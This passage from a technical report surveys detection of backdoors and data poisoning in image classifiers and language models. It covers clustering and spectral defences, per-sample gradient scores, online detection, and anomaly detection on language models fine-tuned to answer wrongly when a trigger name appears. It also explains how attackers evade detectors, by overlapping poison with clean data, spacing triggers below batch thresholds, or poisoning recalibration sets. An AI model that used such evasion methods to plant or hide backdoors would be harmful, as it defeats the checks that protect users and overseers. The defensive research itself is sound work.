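| 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Tamang suggests that the 35% cut-off was responsible, since each half of the target class would exceed it. This is plausible, but Tamang did not check whether 2-means had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. On a set of chest X-rays in which 28% of the target class was poisoned, the same defence flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones.

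Raising the cut-off to 50% would make the defence flag part of every class, including the clean ones, because the smaller of two clusters never holds more than half of a class.

Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures collapse, but the collapse follows from the geometry of the score. The method relies on the poisoned centre being farther from the class mean than the clean centre. The poisoned centre's score is 100 times the clean centre's at the first rate in the table, 4 times at the second, and equal to it at the third. When the two groups are the same size, their centres are equally far from the mean, so the score cannot distinguish them.

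Some of the decline in the table occurs because Tamang replaced each score with the sample's rank within its class. When a third of a class is poisoned, even a perfect method must give many poisoned images moderate ranks. The fourth column gives a perfect method's AUROC. Spectral signatures came close to it at 1% and 5% poisoning but fell far short at 10%.

If more than half of the class is poisoned, the clean samples get the higher scores and form the smaller cluster, so a defender who removes that cluster makes the dataset worse.

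If the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset and the attacker moves a share p of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, poisoning 0.1% of the data is enough to make half of the target class poisoned.

### Poison that overlaps with clean data

The third failure occurs when an attacker shrinks the gap. The extra variance depends on the gap as well as on ε, so this failure has little to do with the amount of poison.

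Ordinary triggers create a wide gap because the trigger largely determines the representation. Tang and colleagues planted a trigger in a traffic-sign classifier using 200 images from a single class, 0.5% of the data. With the trigger added, the classifier assigned more than half of the images from all classes to the attacker's class. The trigger also worked on 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class.

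A source-specific backdoor, with its correctly labelled cover images, weakens this dominance. Tang and colleagues tested activation clustering on 1,376 models with such backdoors, covering all 43 target classes and 32 trigger variants. In that test, catching 95% of infected classes meant flagging 77.5% of clean ones.

The likely cause of that result is that the gap between clean and poisoned images was small compared with the natural variation among traffic signs. The two groups had not merged completely, since SCAn could still separate them. A shortage of poison can't explain the result, because each attack added 800 images to the target class. An average class in this dataset has about 930 images, so close to half of the class was poisoned. The silhouette score, which Tang and colleagues used to judge the clusters, also has no cut-off for cluster size.

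### Can the defender estimate the rate?

A defence that needs ε could estimate it from the data, and Le and colleagues found one clue to its value. They scored the quality of their poisoned models' summaries from 0 to 100, on clean data and on test data with the same share of poison as the training set. The models scored less than 1 point higher on the poisoned test set when the poisoning rate was 1%, and 7 to 9 points higher when it was 10%.

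These differences roughly match a simple calculation. The models scored around 18 on clean functions, so a model that reproduces the attacker's summary perfectly gains about 82 points on each poisoned example. This raises the average by 0.8 points at a poisoning rate of 1% and by 8.2 points at 10%. A defender could in principle estimate the rate from this difference, with one clean test set and one poisoned at the same rate as the training data. At a rate of 0.1%, however, the difference would be 0.08 points, and two clean test sets could easily differ by more than that.

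The estimate also assumes that the poisoned examples behave in a known way. Without this assumption, the defender can find a lower bound on ε but no upper bound, even with unlimited data. Statisticians call the general problem mixture proportion estimation, which means finding one component's share of a mixture using samples from the mixture and samples from the other component.

The lower bound comes from regions of representation space that contain fewer samples than expected. Let D(A) be the share of trusted samples that fall in a region A, and F(A) the share of the untrusted class that does. The clean part of the class alone contributes (1 − ε)D(A), so F(A) cannot be smaller than that. Rearranging gives

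ε ≥ 1 − F(A)/D(A)

For example, if 40% of trusted bird images fall in a region but only 38% of the images labelled "bird" do, at least 5% of the class is poisoned. The defender can search for the region that gives the highest bound, but random error makes the result less reliable when the trusted set is small.

The defender cannot put an upper bound on ε because poisoned samples may resemble clean ones. Suppose a class of 5,250 images contains 250 poisoned images that look nothing like birds. Another class of the same size contains 500 poisoned images. Half of them resemble the poisoned images in the first class, and the other half have representations distributed exactly like those of clean birds. The two classes look the same to the defender, but ε is 4.8% in the first and 9.5% in the second. The same reasoning applies even if every image in a class is poisoned and most look clean.

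To determine ε, the defender must assume that some region contains clean samples and almost no poisoned ones. The lower bound then equals the true rate. This assumption is reasonable when the trigger dominates the representation, but attackers can violate it, for instance with clean-label attacks.

Clustering may split a class into two groups that make up 30% and 70% of it. Without a trusted set, the defender can't tell from the group sizes alone whether the class is 30% poisoned, 70% poisoned, or clean with two natural subgroups.

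### Methods that do not need the rate

Several newer methods automatically set how much data to remove. ASSET, published in 2023, trains a model to minimise a loss on a trusted set, then maximise the same loss on the whole training set. The two steps roughly cancel out on clean data, leaving the model with a low loss on clean samples and a high loss on poisoned ones.

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, tested ASSET against their own method, Telltale. When a clean-label attack had poisoned only 0.05% of CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 90.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. Against a source-specific backdoor, it caught 73.4% but wrongly flagged 37.5% of the clean images. It also flagged 37% of a dataset with no poison in it, which would be about 18,500 images in a clean CIFAR-10. Gao, Peng and colleagues attribute this to ASSET's assumption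 that the data are poisoned. They had an interest in the comparison, but any method meant to work without knowing the poisoning rate should be tested for false alarms on clean data, because an unknown rate may be zero.

Once the model has nearly converged, Telltale records each sample's loss after every round of training and converts this series into frequencies. It then clusters the samples with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions and doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. At poisoning rates between 0.5% and 5% of the dataset, it caught 98.3% to 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean ones. When Gao, Peng and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with 2-means, the method flagged 51% of a clean dataset, because 2-means always returns two groups.

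#### Letting the data set the cut-off

*TraceGuard* filters collections of captioned images before any model trains on them. It computes six features of each example, such as how often its phrases recur and whether images similar to its own have similar captions. It combines these features into five rankings and counts how many place the example in the top 10%. To choose how much to remove, it tries several cut-offs and looks for one that separates examples with high counts from the rest. It then refines the selection by looking for shared phrases or sudden drops in the feature values.

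Over 19 attacks, TraceGuard's adaptive cut-off removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It clearly helped when much of the data was poisoned. When an attack called BadCLIP++ poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, including all the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%. Removing a fixed 5% of the data lowered the success rate only to 97.6%.

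The researchers also compared TraceGuard with an oracle cut-off, which is given the true poisoning rate and removes that share of the examples from the top of a ranking. When an attack called TokenSwap had poisoned half of the data, both methods removed half of the examples. TraceGuard caught 92% of the poison. The oracle cut-off caught only 51%, hardly better than removing examples at random, because knowing the rate helps little when the ranking is poor.

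Other results showed the opposite. When a third attack poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard caught 3.4% of the poisoned examples and left the ASR at 90%, while the oracle cut-off reduced it to 0.01%. When TokenSwap poisoned 25% of the data, TraceGuard caught all the poisoned examples but removed half of the dataset, including a third of the clean examples.

TraceGuard also failed when there was little poison. In tests with BadCLIP++ at four poisoning rates below 5%, it removed 10% of the data each time but none of the poisoned examples. Its features are based on comparing each example with the rest of the collection, so a small poisoned group may leave a pattern too weak to detect. And if no cut-off separates the examples well, the initial selection uses the smallest one available instead of selecting nothing.

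#### Scoring each sample alone

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid comparing samples when they compute their scores. Their method filters data for fine-tuning language models. For each training example, it computes the gradient, the change that the example would make to the model's final layer, as a matrix. It then measures how evenly this change is spread over different directions:

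1. Find the 16 largest singular values of the gradient, s₁ to s₁₆.
2. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
3. Compute the normalised entropy, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is 0 if the whole change is in one direction, 0.5 if it is spread evenly over four directions, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao, Xu and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have a higher H because the model must learn both the trigger and the ordinary task from them.

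GradSentry caught every poisoned example in tests that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four sets of factual questions, with four types of trigger and between 1% and 90% of each dataset poisoned. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its average F1 score was 98.8%, while the scores of two clustering methods fell to 50% or less. Those methods were CUBE, which clusters the model's representations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

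At rates of 5% and below, GradSentry's average F1 was lower, at 82.4%, but still well above that of the clustering methods. It caught all the poison, so only false alarms reduced its F1. An F1 of 82.4% then corresponds to roughly three clean examples in every ten flagged. At the default rate of 10%, GraCeFul often had a higher F1 than GradSentry. On one dataset it scored about 94% against GradSentry's 70–73%, although it missed about a tenth of the poison.

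The table shows how much data each method removed when none of it was poisoned. The datasets differ, so only methods tested on the same data are directly comparable.

| Method | Unpoisoned data | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | CIFAR-10 | 37% |
| Telltale | CIFAR-10 | 1.2% |
| TraceGuard | Image-caption collections from one source | 5–10% |
| TraceGuard | A mixture of four sources | 20% |
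| CUBE | Four question sets | 9–43%, average 27% |
| GraCeFul | Four question sets | 4–48%, average 21% |
| GradSentry | Four question sets | 0.1–11%, average 3% |

GradSentry's success may depend partly on the attacks used to test it. The gradient is a sum of matrices, one for each token the model learns to predict, and each matrix has only one direction. If training covers only the answer, a three-token answer can spread its gradient over at most three directions, which limits H to 0.40. Every attack added the same phrase to the answer, inviting the user to click on a link. This made the poisoned answers longer, which may explain some of the difference in entropy. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds harmless text to dilute the gradient, and GradSentry again caught everything. But that attacker kept the same phrase, so the tests did not cover one-word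 targets.

GradSentry still sets its threshold from the whole dataset. It plots the distribution of H over all the examples, looks for one peak of clean examples and one of poisoned ones, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. The best threshold varied between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so a value that works for one model may miss poison or flag clean data in another. The score also requires the training example's answer, which a user's question does not include.

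## What is lost when inputs arrive one at a time?

A defender who moves from the training set to live traffic no longer has labels or a batch of inputs to compare. The methods described so far cannot cluster a single input, or calculate a class mean or direction of greatest spread from it.

A poisoned training set contains examples of the attack, even if they are unlabeled, but live traffic contains none until the attacker uses the trigger, which may be months after deployment. Someone who only downloaded the model may have no evidence of the attack until the first triggered input arrives.

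The defender also has less time. Someone cleaning a dataset can spend days checking it and then retrain the model, but a deployed model usually has to answer each input promptly. Some services, such as those that process documents overnight, can wait for a batch to accumulate before answering. A car can't wait for another 5,000 traffic signs before responding to one, and a service with 1,000 requests a day would need five days to collect that many inputs.

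Mistakes are also harder to undo. Spectral signatures can miss some poisoned images and still remove enough that the backdoor doesn't survive retraining. At deployment, every triggered input the detector misses can cause harm immediately. If a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs, and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past it.

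By the same arithmetic, the defender has the advantage when the attacker needs many successes. A detector that catches only 30% of triggered inputs has a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm in ten attempts. If the defender can tell that alarm from the false ones, they can withdraw the model before the attacker does most of the damage.

### How large a batch must be

The covariance formulas in the previous section apply when the defender knows a class's covariance exactly. In practice, the defender estimates it from n inputs, each a vector of d numbers, and the estimate is poor when n is small compared with d.

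Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, worked out how poor. Suppose that the inputs are pure noise, with variance σ² in every direction. When n and d are both large, the direction of greatest spread in the sample appears to have a variance of

σ²(1 + √(d/n))²

If the features of clean inputs have variance σ² in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance matrix is about 1.74σ² with 512 dimensions and 5,000 inputs, but about 17.6σ² with only 50 inputs. The excess over σ² comes from sampling, and the direction in which it appears is random.

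A contaminated batch adds a real signal to this noise. As before, the gap Δ between the clean and contaminated groups contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is now the contaminated share of the batch. The top sample direction carries information about the gap only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the top direction has no overlap with the gap. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits Baik, Ben Arous and Péché with discovering the transition. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein proved a more general version that does not require a normally distributed signal.

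The table applies the formula to representations of 512 numbers, the size of the last hidden layer in Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign network. The calculation uses a gap of 4σ, roughly the distance between the clean birds and the marked aeroplanes in the previous section.

| Inputs in the batch | Contaminated share needed | Contaminated inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 or fewer | No share is enough | – |
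| 50 | 28% | 14 |
| 500 | 6.8% | 34 |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 102 |
| 50,000 | 0.64% | 318 |
| 500,000 | 0.20% | 1,002 |

With a larger batch, contamination can be detected when it affects a smaller share of the inputs, but the number of contaminated inputs must be higher. The threshold depends on the ratio of d to n, so for the 2,048 numbers in Kou and colleagues' representation, each batch would have to be four times as large to keep the same threshold.

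Crossing the threshold gives the defender only a rough direction. If s stands for ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ², Nadler's formula for the squared cosine of the angle between the top sample direction and the gap is

R² = (ns²/d − 1) / (ns²/d + s)

For a class of 5,250 samples, 250 of them poisoned, R² is 0.72 and the angle is 32 degrees. R² falls to 0.10 and the angle rises to 71 degrees for a window of 50 inputs, half of them triggered.

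Knowing this direction lets a defender catch far more triggered inputs. Suppose clean and triggered inputs are both normally distributed, and the defender knows the clean distribution exactly and accepts an FPR of 1%. Measuring each input along the true direction of the gap would catch 95% of triggered inputs, and measuring along the direction estimated from the class of 5,250 samples would catch about 86%. A defender with no direction has to use an input's overall distance from the clean mean, which would catch less than 4% because natural variation across 512 dimensions obscures a gap of 4σ in one of them.

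A defender who has the training set can therefore estimate the direction before deployment and then apply it to each input as it arrives. If the defender has only the model, they must estimate the direction from the inputs received after deployment or try to detect triggers without it.

#### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold is exact only in the limit where n and d grow together. Nadler shows that in finite samples the top sample direction becomes increasingly likely to lose all connection with the signal, with no sharp cut-off. The loss itself can be abrupt when the largest variance due to noise overtakes the variance due to the signal. The figures for 32 and 50 inputs are therefore rough.

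The formula also assumes that clean inputs vary equally in every direction. Uneven variation raises the threshold. Under Nadler's approximation, the threshold is about 1.4 times as high if there are far more directions than inputs and the variances of the directions have a standard deviation as large as their mean.

Methods with more information can do better than the top sample direction. Nadler points out that it can help to know that the signal is sparse or smooth. A trusted set also helps, because it shows what clean inputs look like. The threshold therefore applies only to one common way of using a batch.

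#### Rare triggers

A lower trigger prevalence π requires a larger batch. For small π, the formula requires more than dσ⁴/(π²‖Δ‖⁴) inputs, which is 2/π² in the example. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, that is 200 million inputs.

Sorting the traffic by predicted class makes this easier, because successful triggered inputs are all assigned to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an overall prevalence of one in 10,000 becomes about one in 1,000 within the target class. The defender then needs about 2 million inputs from that class, or 20 million in total.

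The service from the first section receives ten million images a day, and ten of them carry the trigger. Even with sorting, it would need about 200 billion images, or 55 years of traffic, to detect the attack. An attacker who knows the defender's window size can also space out the triggered inputs to stay below the threshold.

### Running SCAn online

Tang and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of a batch by building it up as traffic arrives. Their method, SCAn, asks whether two groups describe a class much better than one. In the online version, they first fitted its statistical model to 1,000 clean images. For each new image, the method then does the following:

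1. Add the image to the class that the network assigns to it, and update that class's division into two groups.
2. Find the group that contains the new image.
3. Recalculate the class's anomaly score.
4. Flag the image if the score exceeds the usual cut-off of e² and the image is in the group with fewer of the known clean images.

The table gives the share of clean images that the online version flagged when Tang and colleagues set it to reach a given TPR.

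| Images and backdoor | FPR at 95% TPR | FPR at 99% TPR | FPR at 99.5% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 0.20% | 0.55% | 0.74% |
| Traffic signs, source-specific | 0.32% | 1.10% | 1.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 0.47% | 0.48% | 0.75% |

These rates are low, but they aren't comparable with SCAn's offline rate of 0.15%, which is measured over clean classes instead of clean images. They also come from a test that favors the method. Half of the 4,000 test images carried the trigger, and Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect later ones. If the test mixed clean and attack images evenly, those 50 arrived within about the first 100 images. They made up 2.5% of the attack images, so missing all of them would have lowered the TPR by at most 2.5 percentage points.

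If one query in 10,000 is an attack, the fiftieth attack image would arrive after about 500,000 queries. By then, the attacker would have used the backdoor dozens of times. An attacker who needs fewer successes, or who spreads them across many installations of the same model, might never give any one defender enough examples.

Fifty attack images might not be enough at such a low prevalence, because clean images accumulate too. If the 43 traffic-sign classes were equally common, the target class would have received about 11,600 clean images after 500,000 queries, and the 50 attack images would be 0.4% of its total. In the example with a gap of 4σ, a batch of this size needs about 150 contaminated images to cross the threshold. That figure does not apply directly to SCAn, which uses a trusted covariance instead of the top sample direction, but SCAn's two groups would also be much harder to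 tell apart than in a test where half of the images are attacks. Discarding old images would keep the batch small but would also remove old attack images.

### The same models with and without a batch

The most direct comparison of offline and online detection comes from work on language models deliberately trained to be unreliable. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city had more than 30,000 people, a model given "Bob" checked whether the city was in one of the ten most populous countries. The name acts much like a trigger, although the faulty rule's answer depends on the question and is sometimes correct.

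Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to easy questions containing the name "Alice" and tested whether it could tell hard questions containing "Alice" from hard questions containing the other name. The detector judged each question separately, using the Mahalanobis distance, and reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that this was too easy. Every normal prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and divided the data as follows:

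- The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with four of the Alice-like names.
- The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like ones.

No name or question appeared in both sets, so a detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal while still flagging the faulty rule. With Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations, the extra names raised the AUROC only on modular addition, and lowered it or left it unchanged on every other dataset.

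Johnston and colleagues fitted their online detectors to the trusted set alone. The offline detectors also had the whole test set, but no labels showing which examples were anomalous. The table gives average AUROCs for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
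| Gaussian mixture | Offline | 0.778 | – |
| Local outlier factor, probe features | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |

Quantum entropy is the score from SPECTRE, and here the covariance used for whitening comes from the trusted set. The likelihood ratio compares an input's probability under a normal distribution fitted to the trusted set with its probability under one fitted to the test set. The Gaussian mixture starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them. The local outlier factor flags an input whose surroundings are much emptier than those of its nearest neighbours.

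The best offline score, quantum entropy, beat the best online score by 0.084 on Mistral and 0.029 on Llama. But the other two offline scores did worse than the best online ones, so having a batch of inputs was not enough by itself to outperform online detection. The comparison is slightly unfair to those two, because the results for individual datasets include quantum entropy combined across the network's layers but the other two scores only for separate layers.

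EleutherAI, the research group where much of this work took place, reported a smaller gap for Mistral in an earlier progress update. In that update, Mahalanobis distance on activations, combined across layers, reached 0.871, which is 0.065 below quantum entropy. On other features of the network, quantum entropy no longer led and scored between 0.688 and 0.864.

#### Where the batch helped

These averages combine very different results across datasets. On arithmetic questions, both kinds of detector often reached an AUROC of 1.000 or close to it, so a batch could improve little. A batch helped most on sentiment questions, which ask whether a product review is positive or negative. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.975 on these questions, while no online detector exceeded 0.72. The order was reversed on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, where quantum entropy scored 0.814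 and the best online detector, which used estimates of how each part of the network affected the answer, scored 0.957.

The Llama averages understate what both kinds of detector can do, because on three of the ten datasets the model never properly learned the faulty rule and there was little to detect. Without those three, quantum entropy averages 0.90 and the best online detector, Mahalanobis distance, averages 0.86. About three-quarters of the difference comes from the sentiment questions.

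#### How many of the test inputs were anomalous

Johnston and colleagues don't report the share of anomalous examples in their test set. It was probably about half, since the original collection, *Quirky Models and Datasets*, lists questions once with "Alice" and once with "Bob". The share doesn't directly affect an online detector's AUROC, because the detector never has access to the whole test set. An offline detector benefits from a share near half, because the gap between normal and anomalous examples then adds about 25 times as much variance as it would at 1%.

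In a plot from EleutherAI's update, which covers the middle layers of Mistral on questions about city populations, the direction of greatest variance separated anomalous examples from normal ones, and the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones. With far fewer anomalous examples, the first direction would lose most of its extra variance, and difficulty could become the direction of greatest variance. An offline detector would then probably flag hard questions instead of faulty answers. The measured advantage of 0.084 is therefore a better estimate of the gain from using a batch when attacks are frequent than of the gain on ordinary traffic.

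The advantage of having a batch also depends on the same kind of anomaly appearing repeatedly. EleutherAI's researchers expected the offline problem to be easier in their experiments because the model had only one faulty way of answering each dataset, so the batch held many examples of the same anomaly. An attacker who uses one fixed trigger also produces repeated examples, but planting several triggers can leave the defender with fewer examples of each.

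#### When the gap is too small

Both kinds of detector failed on most of the non-arithmetic datasets with Llama. In a second update, EleutherAI traced much of this to the distance between the two groups in the model's representations. The researchers measured separation as the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance of the representations:

S = ‖Δ‖² / total variance

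Johnston and colleagues found that no Mahalanobis detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and that few performed badly when it was above 0.1. If half of the inputs are anomalous, the gap accounts for a fraction S/4 of the total variance, which is 0.25% when S is 0.01 and 2.5% when S is 0.1. In the earlier example of a 4σ gap in 512 dimensions, S is about 0.03, between these two values.

One dataset of science questions was a clear exception, with poor detection despite a wide separation. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of its trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of its test examples. Normal test inputs therefore looked unfamiliar too, and on Llama even quantum entropy scored 0.386, worse than guessing.

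Detection failed even on some datasets where Llama had learned the faulty rule, such as the one on city populations. There, quantum entropy scored 0.538 and the best online detector scored 0.581 when combined across layers. EleutherAI's researchers concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that their methods cannot reliably detect, and they gave the work a lower priority.

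## How can an alarm threshold be set without knowing the rate?

A deployed detector needs a single alarm threshold, and the defender has to choose it before the first attack. Trusted inputs are enough for this. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, treat the judgement of each input as a hypothesis test:

- The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the same distribution as the clean data.
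- The alternative is that it comes from any other distribution.

The defender wants the highest TPR that keeps the FPR at or below α. This is the Neyman–Pearson formulation. The FPR depends only on how clean inputs score, so the defender can limit it without knowing the poisoning rate ε or the trigger prevalence π.

The alternative hypothesis covers more than triggered inputs, because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like. If the trusted set contains only photographs taken in clear weather, one taken in fog may also depart from the null hypothesis. An alarm is therefore direct evidence only that an input is unusual.

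### From trusted scores to a threshold

Xian and colleagues give each of n trusted inputs a score, where higher means more suspicious. They choose the threshold λ so that

share of trusted scores at or below λ = 1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

and flag any later input that scores λ or more. The number δ is the risk of an unlucky trusted set that the defender is willing to take. Their theorem guarantees that the FPR is at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the trusted inputs and later clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the scores vary continuously.

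The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the share of trusted scores below any value differs from the true share of clean scores below it by at most the square-root term. Adding that term to 1 − α raises the threshold enough to cover the largest such difference.

With 1,000 trusted inputs (the default in the experiments) and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the theorem applies only if α is above 4.3%. An α of 1% requires more than about 18,400 trusted inputs. When α is too small for the theorem to apply, Xian and colleagues use the highest trusted score as the threshold, without a guarantee.

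Far fewer inputs are enough with an exact calculation. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use the k-th lowest trusted score as the threshold. The FPR exceeds α only if at least k trusted scores fall below the point that separates the lowest 1 − α of all clean scores from the rest. Each trusted score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of exceeding α is a binomial probability:

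P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

The defender picks the smallest k that makes this at most δ. Even the highest trusted score works only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives the minimum number of trusted inputs:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, that is 59 inputs for an α of 5% and 299 for an α of 1%. The figure of 18,400 therefore comes from the inequality in the proof, and the problem itself requires fewer inputs.

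#### A guarantee that holds on average

Ordinary conformal calibration is simpler. It gives each new input a p-value based on its rank among the trusted scores:

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The defender flags the input if p is at most α. A clean input is equally likely to take any rank among the trusted inputs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. *RPP* (2026) sets its threshold similarly but uses the lowest scores, because poisoned samples are expected to score unusually low.

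This guarantee holds on average over all the trusted sets the defender might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may be too weak for a company with one expensive trusted set. If that set happens to contain unusually ordinary inputs, the company's FPR will stay too high for as long as it uses the set. Tong and colleagues saw the same problem when they simulated 1,000 datasets. They chose each threshold so that at most 5% of the observed clean scores exceeded it, but only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation did no better.

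The table compares the three rules for 1,000 trusted inputs, an α of 1% and, where it applies, a δ of 0.05. The last column uses the earlier example, in which clean and triggered inputs lie 4σ apart and the defender knows the direction of the gap, and sets the FPR equal to its average.

| Rule | Threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% | TPR in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 10th-highest trusted score | 1.0% | 46% | 95% |
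| Tong and colleagues | 5th-highest | 0.5% | 2.9% | 92% |
| Xian and colleagues | Highest | 0.1% | 0.004% | 82% |

The exact rule lowers TPR by three points and makes an excessive FPR unlikely. The rule of Xian and colleagues is much stricter than necessary, and at first it becomes even stricter as more trusted data is collected. With 18,445 trusted inputs, just enough for the theorem to apply at 1%, the threshold is still the highest trusted score, so the average FPR is about 0.005% and the TPR in the example falls to 55%.

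An advantage of the DKW inequality is that it holds for every threshold at once, so a defender can choose α after looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues give a bound that also holds for every threshold and is much tighter for the highest scores. With 1,000 trusted inputs and δ = 0.1, their bound raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, while the DKW inequality raises it to about 0.04.

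These figures apply to a single threshold for all inputs. A defender who sets a separate threshold for each class needs enough trusted inputs in every class. With 30 trusted images per class, as in Yang et al., the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 3.2%, so an α of 1% would never produce an alarm.

### Separate inputs for the score and the threshold

The guarantees also require trusted inputs that were not used to fit the score. For example, with Mahalanobis distance, the defender estimates a mean and covariance from the trusted set, and these estimates partly fit that set's random variation. As a result, the trusted inputs are closer to the estimated mean than new clean inputs are.

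A threshold can be far too low if it is set using the same inputs that the detector was fitted to. Suppose a defender fits a 512-dimensional covariance to 1,000 normally distributed trusted inputs. The squared distances of those inputs average about 512, but those of new clean inputs average about 1,050. Even with the threshold set at the highest trusted score, the detector would flag almost every new clean input.

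When the covariance is fitted to fewer trusted inputs than the representation has dimensions, every input used in the fit has exactly the same distance, so the defender cannot rank the trusted scores to set a threshold. Kou and colleagues have this problem because they use representations of 2,048 numbers and fit the covariance to fewer than 2,048 steps.

Xian and colleagues calculate the mean, the covariance and the threshold from the same trusted set. They split the set only to choose how far to shrink the covariance (how much to even out its variances). They look for a level at which the scores of the two parts pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative shares. If the parts contain 600 and 400 inputs, the test detects only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more, so it could easily miss an increase in the FPR from 1% to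 5%.

Shrinkage reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example above, the shrinkage level that Xian and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 would bring the two averages to about 450 and 580 if the features vary equally in every direction. Real features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the bias is probably smaller. The FPRs measured in the paper follow the theoretical limit closely, but the plots cover α from 0 to 1 and are too coarse to confirm a limit of 1%.

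The remedy is to split the trusted set. Kou and colleagues use about 38% of their clean steps to fit the mean and covariance, 20% to set up a first screen, and 19% to set the final threshold, and they keep the rest for testing. No app contributes to more than one part. They set the screen to let through 5% of clean steps, and on the test steps it let through 4.7% to 5.1%.

Splitting leaves fewer inputs for setting the threshold. The reported sizes imply that Kou and colleagues set each threshold from about 260 steps, fewer than the 299 that the exact rule needs at 1%. Their ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average across trusted sets. With 260 independent steps, the true FPR would exceed 1% for about a quarter of those sets. Steps from the same app resemble each other, so the threshold is even less certain.

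### When the traffic changes

Conformal guarantees assume that the trusted inputs and a new clean input are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption fails if clean traffic changes after calibration. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. The FPR rises to 3.4% if the average score increases by half a standard deviation, and to 9.2% if it increases by a full standard deviation. A larger trusted set from the old traffic would not correct this.

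*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar failure in a test that looks for backdoors in whole models. The threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models trained with the same recipe. The test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that run. This worked because the researchers knew what had changed. A defender who sees the FPR rise in live traffic may not know whether the cause is a new camera, a new group of users or an attack.

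Even without any change, the limit applies only to clean inputs as a whole. If one class makes up 1% of clean traffic, the detector could flag half of that class and 0.5% of everything else, and the overall false positive rate would still be just under 1%. People who mostly send inputs from that class would find the service almost unusable.

The defender can recalibrate with recent traffic, but some of it may be triggered. If the trusted set has 1,000 inputs and the threshold is the fifth-highest score, five triggered inputs in the set can be enough to defeat the detector. When all five score higher than every clean input, the threshold rises to the lowest of their scores, and the detector catches only the triggered inputs that score above it. The false positive rate stays below the limit, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

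### What the limit leaves open

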